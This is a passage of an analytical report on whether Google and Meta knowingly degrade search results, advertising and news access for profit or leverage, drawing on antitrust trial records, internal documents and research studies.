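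Even people who would switch search engines for a dollar, and so should be the first to leave if Google got worse, mostly stay because they underrate Bing. The court's findings suggest that their low opinion of Bing is out of date on computers, where its quality is comparable to Google's, though Google remains well ahead on phones.

Forgetting has a similar effect. Allcott and colleagues paid another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, then gave no further instructions. Four in five Google users accepted. Of those who switched, 66 percent were still using Bing after a week and 46 percent after two months. In the exit survey, 38 percent of those who had stayed said they preferred Bing, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy to. The researchers estimate that about a third of users pay no attention to which search engine they have, even when changing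 it would take very little effort.

This implies that e, the sensitivity of visits to quality, is at most roughly two thirds. In a demand model fitted to the paper's data, result quality had a small effect on people's choices, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper cites Google's 2020 study as consistent with this result.

The comparison with Google is suggestive but loose. The researchers reversed the order of Bing's results for people they had just paid to try Bing, who may have blamed the worse results on themselves or on Bing being new to them. Long-standing Google users might react more strongly to a decline in something they know well, or might excuse it out of habit. The researchers also have ties to both companies. Gentzkow has worked as a litigation consultant for Google, three of the others used to work at Microsoft Research, and Bing supplied data for part of the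 study.

### Learning to ignore advertisements

Captive users can still cost a search company money by learning to ignore its advertisements. Researchers in Google's search advertising group studied this for years. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how, over the long term, people can become less likely to click on the advertisements on Google's results page ("ads blindness") or more likely to ("ads sightedness").

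*Focus on the Long-Term*, the conference paper behind that summary, attributes both changes to the quality of the advertisements people had previously seen or clicked on, meaning how relevant each advertisement was and how good the page behind it was. People who click on several poor advertisements learn to skip later ones, which reduces the company's revenue from future searches. Because this effect develops slowly, the researchers built a model that predicts it from measurements available in a short experiment. The abstract, which appears on Google Research's *Diane Tang* page, adds that satisfying users could allow companies to show fewer advertisements with a neutral or even positive long-term effect on business. Google's researchers reported that studies of this kind led the company to halve the number of search advertisements it showed on mobile phones.

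Trial exhibits confirm that the people who ran the business knew of the idea. In internal slides, staff at Google (2023) noted that blindness usually takes weeks to become observable, and they treated what users learn as a measure of quality. In a paper on advertising prices, Google (2023) staff wrote that they had a model for checking how small changes affect users in the long term, which helped them decide whether to adjust a launch. They had no equivalent model for how advertisers react to higher prices.

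Ads blindness restrains even a monopolist, because users with no alternative search engine can still stop clicking on ads. But it protects only the quality of the ads. Worse organic results give users no reason to distrust the ads and may lead them to prefer the ads, as happened during the Bing bug. A company that monitored only ads blindness could therefore let its organic results decline without seeing any warning.

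### The revenue emergency of 2019

The experiments show that Google could probably make search worse without losing money. The best evidence of what its managers considered doing comes from a few weeks in early 2019.

On 5 February 2019 Jerry Dischler, an executive in Google's advertising business, emailed senior colleagues that he and a colleague, Shiv, were declaring a "code yellow", an urgent internal effort, over search revenue. Daily figures had been weak, and Google was likely to finish the quarter significantly behind its forecast. Darin Fisher, who worked on the Chrome browser, forwarded the email to Ben Gomes, the head of search. The exchange became a trial exhibit, Fisher and Dischler (2019), *search revenue code yellow*.

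Dischler listed three causes and assigned people to each. Query growth was well below forecast, especially on desktop computers, so he asked the search and Chrome teams to analyse why. Launches meant to raise revenue were slightly behind the previous year's schedule, so he made delivering that quarter's launches in February a top priority. Some types of advertiser, including financial services and car companies, were spending less, so sales staff would work on that. The emergency would end once revenue had met its forecast for at least a week and the launches were on course. Dischler added that Google prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue, and asked recipients not to share the message.

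That last remark refers to what people at Google call a firewall between search and advertising, which is meant to let engineers improve the search engine without thinking about money. The code yellow strained that firewall. During its seven weeks, Google reassigned engineers from search and Chrome to find out why queries had slowed, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Revenue Emergency Blurred Line Between Search, Ads*.

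Gomes (2019) objected the day after the announcement, writing to a colleague, Nick Fox, in an email titled *Getting ridiculous* that "we are getting too close to the money". He thought his team had become too involved with advertising for the good of the product and the company, though he had nothing against more queries or users, and he wanted to think about keeping users for the long run. He ended the email by saying he feared growth had become the only thing people at Google were thinking about, as reported in The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023). Query growth matters to revenue because every query is a chance to show advertisements, a link the Justice Department drew at the trial.

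In another message, quoted in Search Engine Land's *Ex-Google Search head worried his team was too involved with ads*, Gomes wrote that Google could easily increase queries in the short term "in user negative ways". His examples were turning off spelling correction, turning off improvements to ranking and covering the page with suggestions for refining the search. He testified at the trial that he had been "discussing things we would never do".

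His explanation fits the rest of the correspondence, in which he complains that colleagues care too much about growth. Pointing out how easily they could get it by harming users supports that complaint. The message still shows that the head of Google search knew in 2019 that worse results would produce more queries, as had happened by accident with the Bing bug. That knowledge is one part of strategic degradation, but none of these emails shows anyone ordering or making such a change.

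Other exhibits come closer to changes that users would have seen. Search Engine Journal quotes a plan for immediate experiments in Chrome's address bar, where people can type web addresses or searches. The team intended to show more search suggestions and move them up the list, which it described as improving the ranking. This could lead people who were about to go straight to a website to a page with Google's advertisements first. If the team put searches first because they earned more, and knew that many people wanted the website, that would be search diversion. People on Reddit noticed the experiment, and an executive was amused that they took it for a bug. But many people do use the address bar to search, so the plan alone isn't enough to tell which group the change served.

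The pressure began before the emergency. Search Engine Journal also describes a 2017 discussion in which people on the advertising side complained about the separation between the two teams and suggested "query quotas", goals for the search team that would favour queries on which Google could sell advertising.

A target for queries is dangerous because worse results can help a team meet it, as Kohavi and colleagues pointed out in 2012. Moulton wrote in 2025 that users are worse off when they need more searches and more time to accomplish the same thing, and that Google's ranking staff try to count this as a harm. If so, the people who change the ranking gain nothing by making users search twice, but only as long as their managers judge them by that measure and not by total queries.

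The trial record shows that in these emergencies Google raised money at the expense of advertisers rather than users. The District Court found that when managers feared missing a revenue target, they called a code yellow whose top priority was to deliver launches that raised advertising prices. One launch, code-named Sugarshack, increased what advertisers paid for the extra lines of text and links in their ads, and users would have seen little difference.

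Google's response to a speed gap in 2017 is evidence against the idea that it was content to let search decline. Its staff found that year that Bing delivered its first result sooner 98 percent of the time on certain popular queries, and was about 300 milliseconds faster. Google then started Project Folly, a set of projects to reduce delays, which Nayak described as a success. Hardly anyone switches search engines over a third of a second, so a company indifferent to quality would have had little reason to do this.

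Many people are nonetheless sure that Google search has got worse. Moulton attributed this to rising expectations and a declining web, since the market for writing good pages has "basically disappeared". Spam is part of that decline. He was not involved in advertising and said he could not speak about it.

Mehta found that Google's exclusive contracts with browser and phone companies had reduced the incentives to invest and innovate in search. This finding concerns improvements that competition might have produced, many of which would have cost money. It does not establish that Google knowingly made organic results worse when better ones would have cost about the same.

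### What advertisers lost

Mehta did conclude that Google had harmed advertisers by degrading its text advertisements, the sponsored results that consist of words and links. The U.S. Department of Justice had argued in its *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact* (2024) that Google lowered the quality and raised the prices of its search advertisements. Mehta accepted much of this argument and based his conclusion on findings of fact about two changes.

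The first concerned the information in Google's search query report, which lists the searches that led people to click on an advertiser's ads. Advertisers use it to find new keywords to bid on and to block searches that waste their money. Until 2020 the report included every query that had produced even one click. Google then began to leave out any query with fewer than 50 "cookied impressions" a day, meaning views in browsers that carry a tracking file. JPMorgan Chase estimated that the share of its keywords missing from the reports rose from about 5 percent to 20 percent after the change. Advertisers still paid for clicks on the omitted queries, and Google did not tell them the new threshold.

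Google's staff had predicted a substantial loss of data and knew that large customers, including Expedia and Booking.com, had said the loss would harm them. Google gave privacy as its reason, which Mehta called "suspect" because the company's own employees had doubted it. One pointed out that a query does not identify the person who typed it, and Adam Juda, a vice president, questioned whether Google could present the change as a privacy measure without a lot more thought. Some evidence supports Google's explanation. According to another internal document, the decision followed from Google's policy of treating search queries as personal data for this purpose, even though the company had reasonable arguments for treating many of them otherwise.

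The second change took control of keyword matching away from advertisers. Advertisers choose keywords to bid on, and Google decides which queries match them. In 2012 Google began to count misspellings as matches, and advertisers responsible for about a quarter of advertising revenue, including Amazon, opted out. In 2014 Google removed the opt-out, although its staff recognised that this would reduce advertisers' control. It later began to match synonyms and queries with the same meaning. Broader matching puts more bidders into each auction, which pushes prices up. Dischler defended it by saying that asking advertisers to guess every phrase a customer might type, for millions of products, would be an undue burden. That is probably true for a small shop, but it does not explain why Google removed the choice for companies that had already opted out.

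Mehta conceded that these were "arguably small changes", but gave them weight because Google had suffered no consequences for making them. He rejected a third complaint, that Google had stopped telling advertisers the average position of their ads on the page. Few advertisers testified that this had harmed them, a Home Depot witness said the loss "certainly wasn't catastrophic", and no evidence showed that it had raised prices.

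Google's cut to its search query reports comes closer to strategic degradation than anything in the record on organic results. Google knew the cut made the information worse, and cost was probably not the reason, since it had produced the fuller reports for years. Its actual reason is still disputed. Google stood to gain from more crowded auctions and higher prices, and its privacy explanation was weak, but Mehta made no finding that it cut the reports to raise revenue. He also declined to decide whether Google meant to harm competition, because the law did not require him to.

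The evidence that Google acted deliberately is much stronger for ad prices. Its staff raised them in steps small enough to look like ordinary auction fluctuations, and described a 10 percent increase as safe because prices often moved that much from week to week. When Google later interviewed advertisers whose costs had changed, 85 percent blamed themselves, their competitors or the season. Raising prices is not the same as degrading information, but the method would work equally well for both, because a company that knows how large a change its customers will notice can repeatedly make changes just below that size.

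One of the pricing changes also affected what users saw. In 2019 Google introduced an auction that occasionally swaps the scores of the two leading advertisers at random, so that the runner-up's advertisement appears first. Advertisers then bid more to be sure of winning. In tests before the launch, the price of a click on the top advertisement rose by about 5 percent on phones and 6 percent on computers, and Google expected to keep 40 to 50 percent of the gain. The score depends partly on how likely people are to click on the advertisement and partly on the advertiser's bid, so the runner-up is sometimes the better match for the user and sometimes the worse one. The court considered the swap only for its effect on prices.

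## Do platforms tolerate spam and scams because they pay?

Tolerating spammers and fraudsters can be profitable because removing them costs money. The company must pay for reviewers and detection software, and it loses revenue from any spammers and fraudsters who bought ads. Because no detection system is perfect, it also sometimes drives away honest customers. In Eliaz and Spiegler's model, a search company lets in weaker advertisers by charging less per click. A company can get much the same result by not vetting its advertisers.

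### How certain is certain enough?

Suppose a platform has 1,000 advertisers, each paying it 100 a year. Its software accurately estimates how likely each one is to be a fraudster. Twenty advertisers score 95 percent, 60 score 80 percent, 100 score 30 percent, and the other 820 are certainly honest. The platform has to decide how high a score should lead to a ban.

| Score that earns a ban | Fraudsters banned | Honest advertisers banned | Fraudsters left | Revenue lost |
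|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 19 | 1 | 78 | 2% |
| 80% or more | 67 | 13 | 30 | 8% |
| 30% or more | 97 | 83 | 0 | 18% |

Engineers can produce the scores, but choosing a row means deciding how much revenue to give up. A company that cared only about profit would compare the 100 it earns from an advertiser with what a fraudster costs it in lost users, refunds and fines. If that cost were 200, the company would ban an advertiser once it was more than 50 percent sure the advertiser was a fraudster. If the cost were 105, it would need to be more than about 95 percent sure, and if the cost were below 100, it would never ban anyone, however sure it was.

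The example overstates the loss in one respect, because when a company bans an advertiser, the next bidder usually takes the space and pays somewhat less for it. But fraudsters' bids also raise the prices that honest advertisers pay, and the company loses that extra revenue too.

### Spam in product reviews

Search companies earn no fee from spam in organic results, so they have less reason to tolerate it. The German study that Sanderson cites is the best-known measurement of the problem, though its data are now about three years old. Janek Bevendorff and colleagues in Leipzig and Weimar ran 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year and published the results in early 2024. They checked pages for signs of search engine optimization, simple indications of text quality, and affiliate links, which pay the page's owner a commission when a reader buys something.

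Most of the results used affiliate links, although only a small portion of the product reviews on the web did. Pages with more affiliate links tended to have simpler text. An affiliate link does not make a page spam, since careful reviewers also need an income, so these figures are better evidence that the results were heavily commercial than that they were fraudulent.

The short-lived gains after Google's ranking updates are equally consistent with Google failing to keep up with spammers and with Google tolerating spam and doing just enough to quiet complaints. The financial incentives are also ambiguous. Amazon ran by far the most popular affiliate program in the study, so Google and Bing earned nothing directly from most of the affiliate links. But in White's model, a search company gains when poor organic results lead shoppers to turn to ads.

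A better test is whether one company removed a kind of spam that another left in place. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) comes close to such a test.

Spammers get a reputable website to display their text, often promoting something illegal such as gambling, and a search engine then lists the page under that site's name. Researchers searched for such texts in November 2022 and again a year later. On Google, the number of texts fell from 6.9 million to 5.1 million, while the number of distinct contact details in them rose by more than half. On Bing, the number of texts fell from 458,710 to 672. Bing's engineers may have found a fix that Google had not adopted, but spammers may also have lost interest in the smaller search engine. The figures don't show that anyone at Google knew of an affordable remedy and rejected it.

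Later evidence does not suggest that the updates have become more effective. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) covers a period in which Google made three core updates (broad changes to its ranking) and two spam updates. Only 35.7 percent of the addresses returned for a query in October 2023 still appeared in March 2024, yet the updates made no large difference to the average quality of the sites. The researchers warn that the average may hide changes in particular groups of queries.

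Google released at least four spam updates in the first nine months of 2026, so its race with spammers continues. Bevendorff and colleagues expected AI-written pages to make spam harder to fight by blurring the line between it and ordinary content. That effect is now difficult to measure, partly because a fluent machine-written page looks like any other. *User First Intelligence* (2026) also cites trade-press reports that since September Google has served altered results pages to suspected rank trackers, the programs that record which sites appear where. Social and forum sites reportedly replaced the real results on 8 percent of one tracker's pages. Ahrefs, which sells search data, put the share at 5 to 20 percent, depending on the provider. A researcher who collected results automatically this autumn could have mistaken those substitutions for a change in spam.

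### When publishers are the ones demoted

Google has also faced the opposite complaint, that it fights spam too broadly. It introduced a policy against "site reputation abuse" in March 2024 and updated it that November, according to Search Engine Land's *EU investigating Google over site reputation abuse policy*. The policy covers pages that an outside company places on a well-regarded site to benefit from its ranking. *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (Rijo, 2026) gives two examples, a coupon section on a national newspaper's site and casino reviews under a university's address.

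Publishers earn money from such arrangements. ActMeraki, a German media company, complained to the European Commission in April 2025, and other publishers raised similar concerns. That November, the Commission opened an inquiry under the Digital Markets Act into whether Google treated publishers on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms (JURIST, *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy*, 2025). Google called the inquiry "misguided" and "without merit", The Current reported.

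Google gave way in August 2026. Since 30 August, its manual penalties under the policy have not affected results for users in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead rank the section separately from the rest of the site, so it no longer benefits from the host's reputation. The penalties still apply elsewhere, so the same page can rank much higher in Berlin than in Boston. Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* quotes a Commission spokesman who welcomed the change and said officials would monitor it. The Commission did not say it had closed the inquiry, which it had hoped to finish within 12 months.

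Google could have had a commercial motive for the penalties. A coupon page that takes a sale from an advertiser is like the unpaid merchants that cost White's search company money. But the Commission was asking about fairness to publishers, and a rule can be unfair to them while improving results for users. Showing strategic degradation would require evidence that Google's staff believed the demoted pages served users better than their replacements. No such evidence has emerged, so neither this dispute nor the spam study meets the definition.

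### Meta's scam advertisements

Internal documents provide evidence of what staff knew at Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters, later joined by Engen Tham, reported on a cache of them in November and December 2025. The series won a Pulitzer Prize, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints it. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents gave a selective view that distorted the company's approach, and he disputed several of them in detail.

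| Subject | What Meta's staff wrote | Meta's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | Advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10.1% of 2024 revenue, or $16 billion | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and the true figure lower; Meta gave no new one |
| Certainty needed for a ban | At least 95%; likely fraudsters below that pay more to advertise | Higher prices make suspicious advertisers less competitive |
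| Limit on lost revenue | In the first half of 2025, the team vetting advertisers could not cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
| Strategy | Leaders decided to act only in response to impending regulation | This is not company policy |

The $16 billion includes revenue from advertisements for scams, illegal gambling, banned medical products and other prohibited goods. Staff estimated that "higher risk" scam advertisements, those with clear signs of fraud, brought in about $7 billion a year and that Meta showed users 15 billion of them a day.

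Requiring 95 percent certainty before banning an advertiser is hard to defend on users' behalf. The public gains from waiting that long only if wrongly banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as letting a fraudster stay. A ban can ruin a small business, but Meta could have demanded proof of identity from suspects instead of banning them. It charged them more for ads. The higher price should discourage some of them, and Stone said tests found fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue. But Meta also earns more from each suspected fraudster who keeps advertising.

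Meta's rules were looser for large advertisers. Staff wrote that Meta blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and remained on the platform. People who had clicked on a scam ad were shown more of them, because Meta's system matches ads to people's interests. A company that watched only average engagement could easily miss the harm to this group.

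The 0.15 percent limit should be interpreted with more caution. In late 2024, Meta executives planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1 percent to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025, and to 5.8 percent in 2027. The first cut, of 2.8 percentage points, is almost 19 times the limit, so Meta must have expected other advertisers to replace most of the lost revenue, or the limit to cover only part of the effort. Either way, it planned to reduce the problem. Stone said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months.

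#### What happened when Meta tried harder

The clearest sign that Meta could have reduced scam advertising comes from its sales in China. Chinese companies cannot advertise to Facebook users at home, but they can advertise to people abroad, and in 2024 they spent over $18 billion with Meta. Staff calculated that 19 percent of that came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9 percent in the second half of the year. Then, according to one document, managers asked the team to pause after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16 percent.

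Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. Horwitz and Tham could not learn exactly what Zuckerberg did. But in February 2025 managers wrote that Meta would permanently tolerate more misconduct from Chinese advertisers. Stone later described this as a decision to focus on the most serious harms worldwide.

In May 2025 Meta staff found 800 accounts that had brought in $28 million in a month from Chinese advertisements that broke the rules. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies behind them. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts that brought in $2.8 million a month, but first wanted to check that the advertising growth staff did not object. Stone said that the numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

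Banning accounts works poorly because a fraudster can open another with a new email address. Verifying every advertiser's identity would work better. Meta's staff thought the company could introduce verification in any country in under six weeks, at a worldwide cost of about $2 billion, and could lose up to 4.8 percent of its revenue by blocking unverified advertisers. Meta chose to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Google began moving to universal verification in 2020 and says it has verified more than 90 percent of its advertisers.

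#### Regulators and courts

Meta's staff expected fines of up to $1 billion, far less than the $7 billion a year it earned from scam advertisements. In Taiwan, however, regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement, and staff calculated that the total would exceed Meta's profits there. Meta verified its advertisers in time. The Taiwanese government says that investment scam advertisements fell by 96 percent, though it credits other measures as well. Meta's tests found an immediate drop of up to 29 percent in scam advertisements in places that required verification. Meta kept much of the revenue because the blocked advertisements ran more often in other countries, and an employee noted that the harm moved there too.

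The attorney general of the U.S. Virgin Islands sued Meta over scam ads in December 2025, and Santa Clara County in California followed in May 2026. The county alleges that Meta used revenue "guardrails" to block efforts against scams, according to The Star's *California county sues Meta over scam ads* (2026). Meta disputes the claims and plans to fight the suit, the Mountain View Voice reported. In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue. It also alleges that Meta's AI advertising tools sometimes helped the scammers, according to Stanciuc's *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (2026). The Santa Clara and Rhode Island complaints draw on the documents Reuters obtained, so they do not independently confirm those documents.

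Private plaintiffs have had less success. Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over investment scams on Facebook because federal securities law barred the claims. MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads* (2026) covers another dismissal, in June.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that millions of deceptive advertisements were seen billions of times in the EU. The Commission's preliminary view is that Meta did not properly assess or reduce the risk, and that the risk stayed largely unchanged over the company's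 first four annual assessments. Meta can still reply. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam advertisements in the past year. The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide revenue, which would be more than $12 billion on Meta's 2025 figures. The findings concern how well Meta managed the risk, and the Commission has not ruled on why it fell short.

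#### Does it meet the definition?

Meta's staff knew about the fraud, measured it and had ways to reduce it. The hardest condition to meet is that the better version must cost about the same. Verification would cost two billion dollars, about 1.2 percent of Meta's 2024 revenue, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is close enough. The revenue Meta would lose from fraudsters should not count as a cost, because then the lost profit would always make the better version look expensive, and no profitable degradation could meet the condition.

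The May 2025 decision avoids this difficulty. Staff had already identified the accounts, so closing them would have cost Meta little except revenue, and an employee gave revenue as the reason for sparing the agencies. If the documents are accurate and fairly quoted, the decision meets the definition of strategic degradation. The retreat in China probably does too, unless Meta moved its effort to worse harms, as it says it did. Much of the remaining fraud does not meet the definition, because it is the work of criminals Meta was trying to catch and could not. No court has yet tested any of this evidence.

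## Do platforms remove or throttle news to gain bargaining power?

Australia, Canada and the European Union have all passed laws meant to make platforms pay for news. In each place, a large platform responded by removing news for some or all of its users. The platform may lose revenue while the news is gone, and any gain comes later, in the terms of a deal.

### What each side loses without a deal

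An outside option is what each side of a negotiation has left if the two fail to agree. Suppose that without a deal the platform stops showing a publisher's stories. That costs the platform an amount a in advertising revenue, and it costs the publisher an amount b in readers and the money they bring. If the platform pays p for a deal, it is better off by a − p than it would be without one, and the publisher is better off by b + p. Economists often assume that the two sides split the gain equally. Setting the two amounts equal gives:

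- p = (a − b) / 2

With a at 40 and b at 20, the payment is 10 and each side is 30 better off. If a falls to 20, the payment is zero. If a falls to 0, the formula gives −10, meaning the publisher should pay the platform. Publishers do not normally pay for organic results, so in practice the publisher has no claim to payment and lets the platform show its stories for free.

A platform therefore gains by convincing publishers, or the government behind them, that *a* is small. It can do this by removing news and carrying on as before, or by removing news for a few users and publishing the result. It does not need to show that *a* is zero, since any figure up to *b* is enough.

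Removing news also gives the platform information that publishers lack. Publishers see their own losses in their traffic figures within hours, but only the platform can see a, the yearly value of news to the platform. A short removal also costs the platform little. If a is 40, five days without news cost it about 0.55, provided that its revenue recovers at once. If the publisher then gives up a claim to 10 a year, the platform makes up that loss in about three weeks.

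The platform's loss when news disappears, a, also depends on who is negotiating. For example, suppose the platform would lose 40 if ten newspapers all disappeared, and each newspaper would lose 2. If only one disappeared, readers would turn to the other nine, and the platform might lose 1. A newspaper bargaining alone would get nothing, because the platform would lose less than the newspaper. The ten together would get 10, half the difference between the platform's loss of 40 and their combined loss of 20. This is one reason publishers want to bargain as a group or want a government to step in.

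The formula does not include readers' losses, but they matter because voters who lose their news may complain to the government. Removing news can therefore put pressure on politicians as well as publishers.

### Facebook in Australia, 2021

Australia published a draft of its News Media Bargaining Code in July 2020. It would have made Facebook and Google negotiate with news publishers and, if the talks failed, accept a price from an arbitrator who picks one side's final offer. Without a deal, a platform could no longer carry news for free and could avoid the arbitrator only by not carrying news. Facebook threatened that August to block news in Australia. The House of Representatives passed the Code on 17 February 2021, and Facebook stopped Australians from reading or sharing news on its platform the same day.

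Facebook's public case fits the model closely. Clegg (2021), in *The Real Story of What Happened With News on Facebook in Australia*, wrote as Facebook's vice president of global affairs that the service had sent Australian publishers about 5.1 billion free visits the previous year, worth an estimated A$407 million to them. He added that fewer than one in 25 posts in a user's feed linked to a news story. In the model's terms, he was arguing that b was large and a was small. These figures all came from Facebook, and its estimate works out to about 8 Australian cents per visit.

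Facebook's block on news in Australia also took down pages of state health departments, the Bureau of Meteorology and cancer charities while the country was starting its Covid vaccinations, according to *Whistleblowers allege Facebook news blackout was deliberate* (Nicholls, 2022). Fire services, a suicide prevention charity and a family violence helpline lost their pages too, and Facebook blocked its own corporate page. Amnesty International's *Facebook Blocks Australian News Sites From Being Shared on its Platform* (2021) also raised a concern about people in the Pacific islands.

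On 23 February, Facebook and the government agreed to change the law, and Facebook promised to restore news. The Senate passed the amended Code a day later (SBS, *Landmark media bargaining code passes the Senate following new Facebook deal*, 2021). The earlier version had placed platforms under the Code automatically. The new one let the treasurer consider a platform's private deals with publishers before deciding whether to "designate" it, the step that could lead to arbitration. A year later the government had still not designated Facebook. Nicholls thinks it is unclear whether the block produced the amendments or the Senate would have made them anyway. The timing suggests the block did, but Facebook had been in talks with the government for three years.

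#### Was the over-blocking a tactic?

In May 2022 the Wall Street Journal published internal Facebook documents from former employees. Whistleblower Aid had filed complaints on their behalf with the U.S. Department of Justice and Australia's competition regulator. *Whistleblower Complaints Shed Light on Facebook's 2021 Content Ban in Australia* (Popovich, 2022) describes the allegations and the company's denial.

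According to the documents, Facebook already had a list of news organisations' pages, called the News Page Index, but it also used a broader rule that treated a whole web domain as news if at least 60 percent of what people shared from it counted as news. A product manager explained that the policy and legal teams wanted staff "to be over-inclusive and refine as we get more information". The exemptions covered addresses ending in ".gov" but not ".gov.au", which Australian governments use. Facebook gave the affected pages no warning and no means of appeal. Several employees reported the mistakes and proposed fixes, but the team's leaders responded late or hardly at all. Over the next several hours, Facebook extended the block from half of its Australian users to all of them.

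The whistleblowers allege that Facebook blocked too much on purpose, to gain the greatest possible leverage over the Australian Parliament. One of them called the blocking "a hit on civic institutions and emergency services". John Tye, the founder of Whistleblower Aid, alleged a criminal conspiracy to obtain favourable regulation. After the deal, Campbell Brown, who ran Facebook's news partnerships, wrote to other executives that "we landed exactly where we wanted to", according to CorpWatch's *Whistleblowers Allege Facebook Deliberately Blocked Australian Emergency Services and Others*. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, praised the "precision of execution". These emails show that executives were pleased with the outcome, but not that anyone chose to block a hospital.

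Andy Stone, the company's spokesman, said that Facebook had meant to exempt government pages but failed because of a "technical error". He called any other suggestion "categorically and obviously false". Clegg had given a slightly different account a year earlier, writing that the company had to act before the law came into force and so "erred on the side of over-enforcement". The accounts are compatible, since Facebook could have chosen a broad rule out of legal caution and then made errors in the exemptions. The caution had some basis, because a clause in the Code stopped platforms from avoiding it by swapping Australian news for foreign news, and Facebook took that to mean it had to remove all news. Nicholls replies that the Code's definitions of news were reasonably narrow.

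The exemption lists are the best evidence against a planned attack on government pages, because nobody who wanted those pages blocked would have written lists to spare them. But people familiar with the company's thinking told the Journal that executives knew the rule was broad enough to hit government and social services. Managers may also have learned of the damage afterwards and left it in place because it helped them in the negotiation. In support of this, the documents show that Facebook's first act after the handshake deal was to unblock the Australian government's main page by hand, which it could easily have done days earlier. Clegg says that Facebook quickly reversed much of the accidental blocking, so the delay did not apply to every page.

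There is therefore good evidence that Facebook knew about the damage, but its reason for waiting remains an allegation that Australian courts have not ruled on. Nicholls said in 2022 that using a sloppy process once is unlikely to be a crime, but that repeating it elsewhere would make an accident harder to believe.

### Meta in Canada since 2023

The next block came in Canada and has lasted more than three years. In June 2023, Parliament passed the Online News Act, which requires Meta (formerly Facebook) and Google to compensate publishers for the use of their content. In August, Meta began removing news, including news from foreign publishers, from Facebook and Instagram for everyone in Canada. It kept the pages of governments and emergency services available. A narrower block than the Australian one was therefore feasible, although Meta had had two years since then to learn how to do it.

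Draft rules the Canadian government issued that September implied that Meta would owe about C$62 million a year and Google about C$172 million. Google negotiated its share down to C$100 million a year and received an exemption from the Act, while Meta has paid nothing.

The block seems to have cost Meta little. Reuters reported in late August 2023 that outside estimates of Canadians' daily use of Facebook had hardly changed. Those figures covered only the first few weeks, and only Meta knows the effect on its revenue. Still, Meta would probably not have kept up the block for three years to avoid paying C$62 million if the block were losing it a lot of money.

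News outlets lost much more. A year into the block, Canadian outlets had lost about 85 percent of their engagement (likes, comments, shares and the like) on Facebook and Instagram, according to the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research project of McGill University and the University of Toronto. Gains on other social networks did not make up for this, and their total social media engagement fell by 43 percent. About 30 percent of local outlets that had been active on social media no longer were. The Observatory estimated that Canadians saw about 11 million fewer news posts a day. Only 22 percent of Canadians knew about the block.

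That last number matters for the argument about leverage because readers who do not know that news is missing have no reason to blame Meta or to look for news elsewhere. The block still puts pressure on publishers, because they lose traffic whether or not readers understand what has happened. The block became more visible in August 2023, when wildfires forced the evacuation of Yellowknife and the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, accused Meta of putting profits ahead of safety. Meta kept the block and pointed people to official pages.

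Engagement is an imperfect measure of harm, since a like earns a publisher nothing. Newspaper closures would be a more serious harm, but nobody has shown that the block caused many of them. In *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), a letter to the culture minister, the union Unifor says that 142 local outlets have closed in five years. That period began well before the block, and the letter does not attribute the closures to it.

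#### Where the dispute stood in late 2026

Meta was still blocking news links in early November 2026, according to *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook's news blackout remains* (Murray, 2026). Rachel Curran, Meta's director of public policy in Canada, said that month that the company hoped to restore news by the end of the year. She thought trade talks between Canada and the United States would "very likely" settle the matter. *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act* (Heer, 2026) quoted her remarks and called them a likely pressure tactic.

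Two weeks later Politico reported, citing an unnamed official, that the two sides had been close to a deal before Canada ended the trade talks in August. Under the terms reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026), Meta would stop blocking news, pursue commercial deals with publishers and pay for two positions at the body that distributes Google's money, in exchange for an exemption from the Act. Marc Miller, the culture minister, declined to discuss the talks with Meta.

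If those terms are accurate, Meta would be roughly back where it was before the law, free to choose which publishers to pay. In the critical blog post *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*, howardalaw (2026) expects Meta to seek licences to use publishers' content in its AI products, as it has already done with Reuters and News Corp. Canadian publishers would again get free distribution on Facebook. Unifor wants the government to reject any deal worth less than Google's C$100 million a year.

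Meta's block may also be incomplete. howardalaw complains that some minor outlets post stories from the Canadian Press news agency on Meta's platforms every day. This could have legal consequences, because the Act covers only companies that make news available. By 21 November, the CRTC, Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, had spent 290 days considering a legal challenge without deciding it.

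### Google's European experiment

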